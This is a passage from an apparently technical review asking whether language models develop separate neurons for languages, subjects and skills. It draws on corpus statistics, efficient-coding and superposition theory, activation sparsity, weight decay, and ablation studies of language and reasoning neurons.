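Range independence depends on which combinations of topic and format occur. If the two were statistically independent, pages combining the smallest topic (adult content, 1.1 per cent) with the smallest format (FAQ lists, 0.4 per cent) would account for about 8.8 million of the 200 billion tokens. Some real combinations are scarcer than independence implies. When Wettig and colleagues designed new training mixtures by choosing topics and formats independently, they sometimes needed more pages of a combination than the corpus contained. But most topics probably occur in most formats, and the efficient-coding theory then favours separate units for topic and format.

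Wettig and colleagues gave each page only one topic, so two topics never occur together in their labels, even though real subjects overlap. Hojel and colleagues allowed a second label and applied their scheme to FineMath 3+, a collection of web pages selected for mathematics. Only 61.9 per cent of its pages had mathematics as their first or second label. Many of the others were about physics or economics, which use mathematics.

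### A table of language against subject

The larger languages cover broadly similar subjects. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares the topics of news texts in seven South Slavic web corpora. The same five topics are the most common overall, although sport makes up a fifth of the news in Macedonian and politics a fifth in Montenegrin. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) compared six European languages in a uniformly processed web collection. The pages differed most across languages in how commercial and information-dense they were, and less in educational value and signs of reasoning. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes German and French web text as close to English on 12 features of narrative.

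Small languages have much narrower coverage. In *FineWeb2* (2025), 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script pairs draw more than half of their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. The table below illustrates these patterns and does not report actual counts. The third language in it is invented and has only scripture as text.

| | Sport | Mathematics | Scripture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | common | rare | common |
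| German | common | rare | common |
| Small language | absent | absent | common |

To apply the efficient-coding theory, let $s_1$ be 1 for text in a given language and $s_2$ be 1 for text on a given subject, with both 0 otherwise. A unit that responds to either one has squared activity

$$(s_1+s_2)^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2s_1s_2.$$

If a share $q$ of the text has both properties, this unit's average squared activity is $2q$ higher than the total for two separate units.

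German and mathematics are range independent, because text in German and in other languages can be mathematical or not. The theory therefore predicts separate units, but the saving is tiny. German makes up 18 per cent of the 2.27 trillion tokens in the six-language collection that *DAiSy* (2026) describes. If 0.5 per cent of the text in every language is about mathematics, $q$ is about 0.0009. Separate units then save about 0.002, or 1 per cent of their cost of 0.183. A network that tolerates some error might ignore such a rare combination, as one of Dorrell and colleagues' networks did.

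For the small language and mathematics, $q$ is 0 and the costs are equal, as they were for faces and objects. For the small language and scripture, suppose 5 per cent of all text is scripture and 1 per cent is in the small language. Separate units have a total cost of $0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06$. Because the small language never occurs without scripture, a unit can code scripture minus the small language without going negative. That unit is active only for scripture in other languages, so its cost plus that of a unit for the small language is $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$. The theorem's inequality fails for this combination, and the best code includes some mixing.

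Languages such as French and German are also close to the case of faces and objects, because hardly any text is in both. So if trained models separate languages, interference during learning is again a more likely cause than pressure to reduce activity.

### Two languages on a page, several skills in a sentence

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often two languages appear on the same web page. They took 60 billion tokens each of English, German, Spanish and French web text and searched for pages that combined English with one of the other three. They first filtered for pages with sentences in both languages, then checked those pages with a language model. Only about 2 per cent of the corpus was bilingual. In 72 per cent of the bilingual documents, the text in one language was related to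 the text in the other but did not translate it, as when an English article contains a French quotation. Another 14 per cent contained translations, and the rest were mostly accidental mixtures, such as an English page with a French notice about software.

The share of pages containing both languages overstates how often a model needs both at once, because a translated page usually has one language per paragraph. But some text switches languages within a sentence. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) describes English text with single words annotated in Chinese or replaced with Chinese words.

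Predicting one sentence, by contrast, often requires several skills. One example is "Marie Curie was born in November 1867 and died in July 1934, aged 66." To predict the final number, a model must use grammar to identify that an age comes next and arithmetic to subtract the years, which gives 67. It must then subtract one more year because July comes before November, so she died before her birthday that year.

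This difference affects specialization in two opposite ways. A network can keep the units for one language silent throughout a page in another, much as context inputs silenced units in Flesch and colleagues' networks, but it can't silence its grammar units while it does arithmetic. The error on "66" also reaches all the units active at that point, whichever skill caused it, which makes it harder for training to assign each skill its own units. On the other hand, $q$ is large for skills that a model often needs together. If two skills are both active on 30 per cent of tokens, a penalty on activity would be 0.6 higher for one shared unit than for separate units, and so would favour separation.

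Languages can also share computations without appearing together. Shao and colleagues trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on pairs of languages, with and without the bilingual pages. Removing these pages lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8, and restoring only the translated pages raised it to 20.2. But performance on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4 per cent. The models apparently learned to relate the meanings of sentences across languages from almost entirely separate texts. Shao and colleagues did not ablate units, so these results don't show whether the languages used the same units.

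### The hypothesis of discrete skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that everything a network learns divides into discrete skills, called quanta. In this theory, a network learns the most frequently used skills first, and the frequency of use falls as a power law. The theory was meant to explain why a language model's average error falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly.

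Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, and each skill lowers the error by the same amount whenever it is needed. After a network has learned the first $n$ skills, the error it could still remove is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{n^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}.$$

If every skill takes up the same capacity, $n$ is proportional to the size of the network, and the removable error falls as size to the power $-(\alpha-1)$. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the removable error falls as training time to the power $-(\alpha-1)/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 1.5$, the two exponents are $-0.5$ and about $-0.33$. The network learns each skill abruptly, but the error averaged over many skills falls smoothly.

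The prediction held on toy datasets. To test it on language models, Michaud and colleagues used gradients to automatically group the models' predictions into skills. They tentatively found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law.

Later work supports parts of the idea and challenges others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates the effect of training time. The paper's alternative Domino model, in which learning one skill sets off the next, gives equal exponents for size and time. This seems closer to published results, though the paper does not present the model as a full account. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence of sudden improvements, not visible in the average error, on particular groups of examples.

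Performance can improve suddenly even when a skill is learned gradually. The networks in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gradually built up internal features that had little visible effect, then abruptly mastered the whole task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the groups they find often don't correspond to skills a person would recognize. It also criticizes the usual assumption that skills are independent and that their benefits add up. Models often learn the components of a task before the whole, as the parity networks described earlier did.

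Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns when networks learn skills and how much each skill reduces the error, not which units each skill uses.

### Inputs, cues and outputs

A language model encodes all text with one vocabulary of tokens, but different kinds of text use different parts of it. Two languages in different scripts share few tokens, while a history page and a biology page share most of their common words. Topics are still fairly easy to tell apart. When Wettig and colleagues clustered pages by their embeddings from a trained model, the clusters matched topics much better than formats (normalized mutual information of 0.46 versus 0.13).

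The model also has no input like the rule units that specified the task for Yang and colleagues' recurrent networks. It has to infer what kind of text it is reading, but this is often possible. Wettig and colleagues' classifier identified topics with 92.1 per cent accuracy from the text alone and 93.5 per cent when it also had the web address. For formats, accuracy was 88.9 and 91.8 per cent. These figures cover only pages that the large model had labelled with confidence. The classifier could also read far ahead, whereas a language model has to predict a page's first sentences before seeing much of the page. An explicit cue may therefore still help, and Wettig and colleagues mention earlier work in which information about each page's source improved pretraining.

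In pretraining, each weight update also averages over many topics. The recurrent networks trained on one task per batch, but each batch in Wettig and colleagues' training runs contained 256 passages.

A language model outputs a single list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. Skills such as grammar and arithmetic contribute to the same prediction, while two languages mostly use different tokens. Specialization does not require separate outputs, since Yang and colleagues' networks developed clusters even though their tasks shared outputs. But Csordás and colleagues found that separate inputs and outputs can lead a network to use different weights for the same sums. Two languages are a similar case, because a model may have to express the same fact in both.

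The table compares three kinds of pair. The entries for tokens are rough judgements.

| | Two languages | Two school subjects | Grammar and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | mostly different | mostly shared | shared |
| Cue in the text | usually clear within a sentence | usually clear from the page | often none, as both are needed |
| Output tokens | mostly different | mostly shared | partly shared |
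| Occurrence together | about 2 per cent of pages | common for related subjects | common within a sentence |

The evidence from small networks suggests that separate units are most likely to form for different languages, and that code is similar because it has distinctive symbols. Separate units are less likely for school subjects, because shared vocabulary and reasoning favour common units. This fits the contrast between languages and subjects that researchers have found in trained models. Grammar and arithmetic require different computations, which favours separate units, but the separation is harder to learn because no cue switches between the two.

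For skills, the most important frequencies are how often predicting a single token requires two particular skills. These are still missing, and the data from Wettig and colleagues and from Hojel and colleagues can't supply them because both groups labelled whole pages. A full count of documents by language and subject would be easier to produce. Idahl and colleagues have released labels for three billion documents, including each document's industry and kind of technical content, but their published comparison of languages mainly covers quality and type of content.

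## Are capacity, activity and connections scarce in pretraining?

In the small networks, researchers deliberately created scarcity by limiting units or connections, or by adding a penalty. Developers of language models usually don't try to do this, but a model can still run short of a resource if its training text contains more than it can store, or if ordinary training has side effects that resemble a penalty.

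### Parameters and training tokens

One way to measure a model's capacity is to train it on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and see how much it memorizes. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) found that memorization in GPT-style transformers levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a separate estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts.

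The table applies the 3.6-bit figure to open models from *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset by the research institute Epoch AI. Chinchilla is the 2022 model behind the estimate that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixtures of experts, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, so each token uses only some of the parameters.

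| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Capacity per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 20 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3-70B | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 | 18 | 554 | 554 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 484 | 0.23 |

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open models grew 3.1-fold per year from 2022 to 2025. Mixtures of experts have kept the ratio of training tokens to total parameters near Chinchilla's, so these models have more room to store information, but each token can use only a small part of it.

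All of these models have far too little capacity to store their training text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) trained a billion-parameter model whose average error on new text was 2.61, or about 3.8 bits per token. Storing the text exactly would take about that many bits for every token, over 200 times the capacity Llama 3-70B has per training token. A larger model predicts better and so needs fewer bits, but the gap remains very large. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize.

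Networks have far fewer neurons than parameters. The feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-32B contain about 1.8 million neurons, each with 15,360 weights, and the model trained on about 10 million tokens per neuron. That many neurons is plenty for a few dozen broad skills, since Yang and colleagues' recurrent networks learned 20 tasks with 256 units. But it is very few compared with the number of separate facts and patterns in web text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

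So capacity is scarce in pretraining, but not necessarily in the same way as in modules too small to recognize both digits. There is no comparable evidence that half of a language model's neurons would be too few to handle two tasks such as grammar and arithmetic.

### Several features in one unit

A shortage of units can also lead a network to store several features in the same units, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, gives the equations of their basic model, which compresses features $x$ into a smaller hidden layer $h$ and then tries to recover them:

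$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = [W^\top h + b]_+, \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i a_i(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The number $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The model assumes that features outnumber units, that each feature is usually absent, and that some features matter more than others.

The smallest example has two equally important features and one hidden unit. Let each feature be 1 in a share $p$ of examples and 0 otherwise, and let both be 1 in a share $q$. If the unit represents only the first feature and the network always outputs 0 for the second, the average error is $p$. If the unit instead carries $h = x_1 - x_2$, the network can output $[h]_+$ for the first feature and $[-h]_+$ for the second. This is correct unless both features are present, when they cancel and the error is 2, so the average error is $2q$. Sharing is therefore better whenever

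$$q < p/2.$$

If two features are independent and each is present in 1 per cent of examples, sharing lowers the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. If each is present in 40 per cent of examples and both are present together in 30 per cent, sharing raises the error from 0.4 to 0.6.

The hidden unit in this example can be negative, unlike a rectifier. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 hidden rectifier neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each absolute value takes two neurons if nothing is shared, because $|x| = [x]_+ + [-x]_+$, so only 20 features could have their own neurons. As the features became rarer, more neurons served several of them. The most important features tended to keep their own neurons.

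The theory of efficient coding assumes that units are plentiful. Under that assumption, when two features never occur together, having them share a unit is as good as giving each its own. If units are scarce, sharing is better.

This need not conflict with the results of Béna and Goodman. In their task, both digits were present in every example, and each module was short of units but the whole network was not. Superposition is useful when the whole network has too few units and the features are seldom active at the same time. Specialization and superposition can also occur in the same network. Two large groups of neurons might do different jobs, while each neuron within a group represents several features used in that group's job.

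In language models, however, superposition means that languages may not get separate neurons. Features interfere least when they share a neuron if they almost never occur together, such as a German verb ending and a Python command. Grammar and arithmetic are often needed for the same token, so sharing a neuron between them causes more interference. A shortage of neurons therefore favours sharing between the kinds of text that have the clearest cues and the most distinct tokens. We can't tell from the toy models whether this effect is stronger than the one favouring separate neurons, because the models' features have no cues and aren't grouped into larger jobs.

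### How many neurons are active

Transformers with rectifier units develop very sparse activity during training, even without a penalty on activity. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, trained T5-Base, a model that fills in missing stretches of web text. At the start of training, about 50 per cent of its feed-forward neurons were active on a typical token, as expected from random weights. By the end, the average was 2.7 per cent. This was not because neurons had stopped working. In the first layer, every neuron was active on some tokens, but 93.5 per cent were active less than a tenth of the time.

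Li and colleagues looked for the cause of sparse activation by removing structure from the data. Image transformers trained with random labels or on random pixels still ended with fewer than 10 per cent of neurons active in each layer. When both labels and pixels were random and no example repeated, the share rose to between 10 and 20 per cent in the middle layers, still well below the 50 per cent active before training.

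They also offered a partial explanation. Let the output be $f = \sum_j v_j[p_j]_+$, where $p_j$ is the summed input to neuron $j$ and $v_j$ its outgoing weights. For half the squared error, the derivative with respect to the input of an active neuron $i$ is

$$v_i \cdot (f - y) = \sum_j [p_j]_+\, v_i \cdot v_j - v_i \cdot y.$$

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random, with an average of zero, and independent of the target $y$. Every term then averages to zero except the one for $j = i$, which leaves $p_i\langle\lVert v_i\rVert^2\rangle$. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers the neuron's activity. An untrained neuron adds only noise to the output, so reducing its activity reduces the error. The argument no longer applies once training has adapted the outgoing weights to the targets, although activity stays sparse. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) also finds that a drift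 in the weights during training makes rectifier networks sparse.

Sparse activity appears even when there is nothing meaningful to learn, so it is poor evidence of functional specialization. It does make specialization easier, because rectifier neurons are protected from interference while they are silent.

Most current models no longer use rectifiers. *Prox* (2026) identifies SwiGLU as the most widely used gated design, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU block adds

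$$W_d\left[(W_u h) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h)\right]$$

to the residual stream, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. For a gate input of $-5$, SiLU gives about $-0.03$, which nearly closes the gate without reaching zero.

The change to smooth functions was not necessary for good performance. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with rectifier, GELU (another smooth function) and SiLU units on 100 billion tokens. They performed similarly, but the smooth functions produced much less sparsity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found equal prediction error for rectifiers and SiLU at 1.5 billion parameters. In *Sparsing Law* (2024), more training data made rectifier models sparser and SiLU models less sparse, so the long training of recent models may make their activity denser.

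Gated neurons are almost never exactly zero, so in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many a model can lose with little effect on its accuracy. For each token, they set the smallest activities in every feed-forward layer to zero and found the largest share they could remove while keeping 99 per cent of the model's accuracy. The table lists some of the pretrained models they tested.

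| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Share removable per token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 131,072 | 44 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 458,752 | 52 |
| Gemma3-1B | 179,712 | 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1,333,248 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 116,736 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,769,472 | 66 |

Larger models usually tolerated losing more neurons. Even in Gemma3-27B, though, a quarter of the neurons had to stay active, far more than the 2.7 per cent active in T5-Base. The two figures measure different things, and Szatkowski and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound on sparsity, but gated models probably use a larger share of their neurons on each token.

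Gating also allows negative activity, because a SwiGLU neuron's activity is a product and one factor, $W_u h$, can have either sign. Two of the arguments for separate units, the efficient-coding theory and Driscoll and colleagues' argument about orthogonal patterns, assume non-negative activity, so neither applies directly to these neurons. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, nevertheless suggests that gates encourage modularity by opening different pathways for different inputs. This is plausible, since a nearly closed gate also nearly blocks the gradient, but it needs evidence from ablations.

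### Weight decay and the optimizer

The usual pretraining loss has no term for activity. The only common explicit pressure is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With AdamW, the standard optimizer, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda\theta_t\right),$$

where $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The common default is $\lambda = 0.1$.

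Weight decay resembles the weight penalty in the theory, but it may not limit capacity. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on web text. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each training step changes them by a larger proportion. When the researchers removed the decay and adjusted the learning rate to give the same proportional change, the error followed the same course throughout training. They conclude that weight decay in language models works by changing the learning rate. But the experiment compared only the error, and networks with the same error can divide their work differently.

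Stronger weight decay changes a model's internal structure, and it can favour simple structure because of how weights multiply. If a rectifier neuron's incoming weights have length $u$ and its outgoing weights have length $v$, its effect on the output depends on those lengths only through the product $uv$. The smallest value of $u^2 + v^2$ for a given product is $2uv$, so a penalty on squared weights becomes a penalty proportional to $uv$, the strength of the whole neuron. This can push weak neurons to zero. For the same reason, weight decay on pairs of attention matrices favours low rank, meaning that the matrices use fewer independent directions.

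Han, Bordt and colleagues tested the prediction for attention in models of up to 4 billion parameters. At the default weight decay of 0.1, the attention matrices kept nearly their full rank. A tenfold increase roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine where attention goes, but barely affected those that carry the information. Stronger decay also made linear probes for topic and sentiment more accurate, which means the information was easier to read out, but not necessarily that separate neurons carried it.

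The default weight decay therefore seems to put little pressure on the network to use fewer resources. Developers who want the lowest pretraining error have no reason to raise it for long training runs. Han, Bordt and colleagues got the lowest error with decay between 0.5 and 1 at 20 tokens per parameter, but at 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 was better than 0.3 or 1. Weak decay may also lead features to share dimensions. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the network represented nearly all features in superposition when decay was small, but only about as many features as it had dimensions when decay was large. The decay strengths in that model are not directly comparable with those used in pretraining.

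The AdamW optimizer divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight with a gradient ten times as large doesn't take steps ten times as large. This should reduce the head start of shared paths in the neural race model, although nobody seems to have tested it there. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam, on which AdamW is based, learns a richer set of features than plain gradient descent, which favours simple ones.

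According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), gradient descent learns features one at a time, the strongest first, while Muon, a newer optimizer, learns them all at the same rate. The paper warns that separate attention heads may then learn related concepts that could have shared a representation. Its transformer experiments used only two layers, but they suggest that the choice of optimizer could affect specialization even with the same data and network size.

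### Connections through a shared stream

A standard transformer places no limit on connections between groups of neurons. In Llama3.1-8B, every feed-forward neuron reads all 4,096 entries of the residual stream and can write to all of them. If neuron $i$ writes along the direction $v_i$ and a neuron $j$ in a later layer reads along $r_j$, the strength of the direct link between them is roughly $r_j \cdot v_i$. Any neuron can therefore influence any neuron in a later layer.

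Béna and Goodman's most specialized modules were joined by a narrow link. A transformer's architecture provides no such link between two groups of neurons, however the neurons are divided. Training could create one, for example by having each group use its own half of the residual stream's dimensions, but the usual loss doesn't reward this.

The residual stream is also narrow relative to the number of neurons that write to it. Llama3.1-8B has 112 feed-forward neurons for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so their outputs can't all have orthogonal directions. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. Many features can therefore share the stream with only slight interference, as long as few are present at once. The stream's limited width constrains the whole network and encourages superposition in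 the stream, whereas Béna and Goodman limited communication between two particular groups of neurons.

Attention has narrow links because each head can compare and copy only a limited number of directions. These links connect different positions in the text and don't isolate one group of feed-forward neurons from another. Mixtures of experts come closer to having separate modules, but their experts still read from and write to the same residual stream.

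### Rich and lazy learning at scale

Two observations suggest that language models are not in the lazy regime, in which hidden units barely change. In T5-Base, the share of active neurons falls from 50 to 2.7 per cent during training, which is a large change in what the units respond to. Weight decay also shrinks the random starting weights. In D'Angelo and colleagues' training runs, the learning rate fell gradually from 0.0006 to 0.00006 over 50,000 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1, the starting weights would shrink to about a fifth of their original size ($e^{-1.65}$), so the weights can't stay close to where they began.

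Very deep models can still become partly lazy, depending on how developers scale the initial weights and learning rates as models grow. A common choice is to multiply each block's contribution to the residual stream by $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two matrices, and training changes each by a fraction $\delta$. Over all layers, the changes that are linear in $\delta$ add up to about $L^{1-\alpha}\delta$, and those that depend on changing both matrices add up to about $L^{1-\alpha}\delta^2$. The linear part stays the same size as the model gets deeper only if $\delta$ is about $L^{\alpha-1}$. The second part is then also about $L^{\alpha-1}$, which shrinks with depth when $\alpha < 1$.

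With 100 layers and $\alpha = 1/2$, the second part is a tenth of the first, and this ratio shrinks further as layers are added, so each block behaves increasingly like a linear function of its weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the two parts stay comparable at any depth. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a scaling rule can let developers reuse the same learning rate at every depth and still leave layers lazy in this sense. The paper's own rule, CompleteP, uses $\alpha = 1$ to keep every layer out of the lazy regime, and used 12 to 34 per cent less computation than the best earlier rule.

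*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a different family of optimizers. Of the values 0, 1/2 and 1, only $\alpha = 1$ gave consistently lower error as models became deeper, so developers have a practical reason to keep large models in the rich regime. The comparison also implies that models with the same architecture and data may differ in how far their layers have moved from lazy learning if they were trained with different scaling rules.

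## Neurons for different kinds of reasoning in trained language models

Several groups have looked for separate neurons for skills such as grammar and arithmetic in trained language models, although the models often need both skills in the same sentence. These groups took their categories from brain research. The human brain has a language network that responds to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or computer code. Other brain networks respond to demanding formal problems, to questions about people's minds, and to questions about how objects behave.

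### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network by comparing brain activity for sentences and for lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same comparison to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then ranked its units by how reliably they were more active for the sentences. The units were entries of the residual stream after each block, not feed-forward neurons.

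In ten of the models, setting the most selective 0.125 per cent of units to zero clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. In examples from five models, removing 1 per cent of the units selected for language turned the continuation of "The quick brown fox" into nonsense.

AlKhamissi and colleagues searched ten language models for units specialized for reasoning, with mixed results. They looked for formal-reasoning units by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic, and for social-reasoning units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialized units for formal reasoning in only three models and for social reasoning in four. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and the study used only one test for each kind of reasoning.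 The method also couldn't show a double dissociation between language and reasoning, because a model without its language units can't understand a question in words.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest another reason for the damage. Some units have activities up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just rounding those activities can ruin a model. A search for large differences in activity tends to find these outliers, which a random sample rarely includes. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides each difference by its variability, so a unit does not rank higher just because its activity is large. The selected units could still include some outliers, and the comparison with random units would not reveal this.

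### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits, small parts of a model that can do a task while the rest of the model processes a different version of the problem. They studied ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks concerned the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The other five required reasoning, factual knowledge or keeping track of a situation. Each circuit contained just enough connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks to recover 85 per cent of the model's performance.

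The circuits for linguistic form overlapped little with one another, though they should overlap strongly if language had its own region. Their median overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number in at least one of the two circuits, was 0.15. The median was 0.11 between circuits for the other five tasks, and also 0.11 between the two groups. Every circuit included every feed-forward block.

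The groups separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. The median share of performance recovered was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two tasks in the other group. Between groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. This test gives more weight to the connections that matter most, which may be why it showed a division that counting connections did not. All these shares are low, so even within a group, one task's circuit performed poorly on another task.

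### Estimating each neuron's contribution

Han and colleagues divided reasoning into three domains and studied six larger models from four families. The models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and had been further trained to follow instructions. The 46 tasks consisted of minimal pairs, in which two versions of a problem differ in one relevant detail and have different answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Original | Alternative | Answers |
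|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses | The actress | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = | 130 − 129 = | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in a bath | An iron chain in a pool | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition | Ali lost the competition | joyful / sad |

The formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. Han and colleagues used only pairs that a model got right in both versions, and only tasks on which it did so at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

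They wanted to know how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if one neuron took its activity from the alternative version. Testing every neuron separately would require more than a million runs per problem. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each version and one calculation of gradients. Let $m$ be the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative answer. The attribution of neuron $i$ is

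$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity just before the answer. The table applies the formula to four invented neurons. The original prompt is "The keys on the table", the alternative is "The key on the table", and $m$ is the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
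|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Neuron A detects the plural and strongly affects the verb. Neuron B also detects the plural but has little effect on the verb. Neuron D is more active for the singular and makes the model more likely to choose "is", so its low activity after "keys" makes "are" more likely.

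Neuron C affects the verb but has the same activity in both versions, so its attribution is zero. The method therefore leaves out neurons that both versions use in the same way, such as those that recognize the format of the question. For the same reason, it could miss neurons that are needed for reading in every domain.

The estimate is exact only if $m$ changes linearly with the neuron's activity $z$. If $m$ contained the term $z^2$ and $z$ fell from 2 to 0, the true change would be 4, but the estimate would be 8 with the gradient at $z = 2$ and 0 with the gradient at $z = 0$. Han and colleagues therefore checked their results by ablation.

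### Overlap between tasks

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attributions over all problems and selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for either. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

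If two tasks each have $k$ top neurons and share a fraction $s$ of them, the overlap is

$$\frac{sk}{2k - sk} = \frac{s}{2-s}.$$

An overlap of 12.9 per cent means the tasks share about 23 per cent of their top neurons, and an overlap of 3.0 per cent means they share about 6 per cent. Random selection would give only 0.1 per cent. So even two tasks in the same domain had mostly different top neurons, but tasks from different domains still shared far more of them than expected by chance.

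All six models showed the same pattern. Grouping the tasks automatically by overlap produced groups that largely matched the four domains. Neurons for different domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language also had some in the early layers.

### Ablation

To test what the neurons did, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activity while the model did a second task. They substituted the same neurons' activity on the alternative version of that task's problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The table lists overlap in per cent and accuracy losses in percentage points.

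| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss in this domain from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

These are double dissociations for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. The difference for social reasoning was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning has the most weight in the overall average because its 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. If the four domains were weighted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points, still far more than the loss across domains.

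The language result is compatible with that of AlKhamissi and colleagues because the two groups selected different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that respond to sentences in general, and their models could no longer understand questions without them. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that determine the choice between answers such as "stand" and "stands". A model can lose the ability to make that choice and still understand a question about floating objects.

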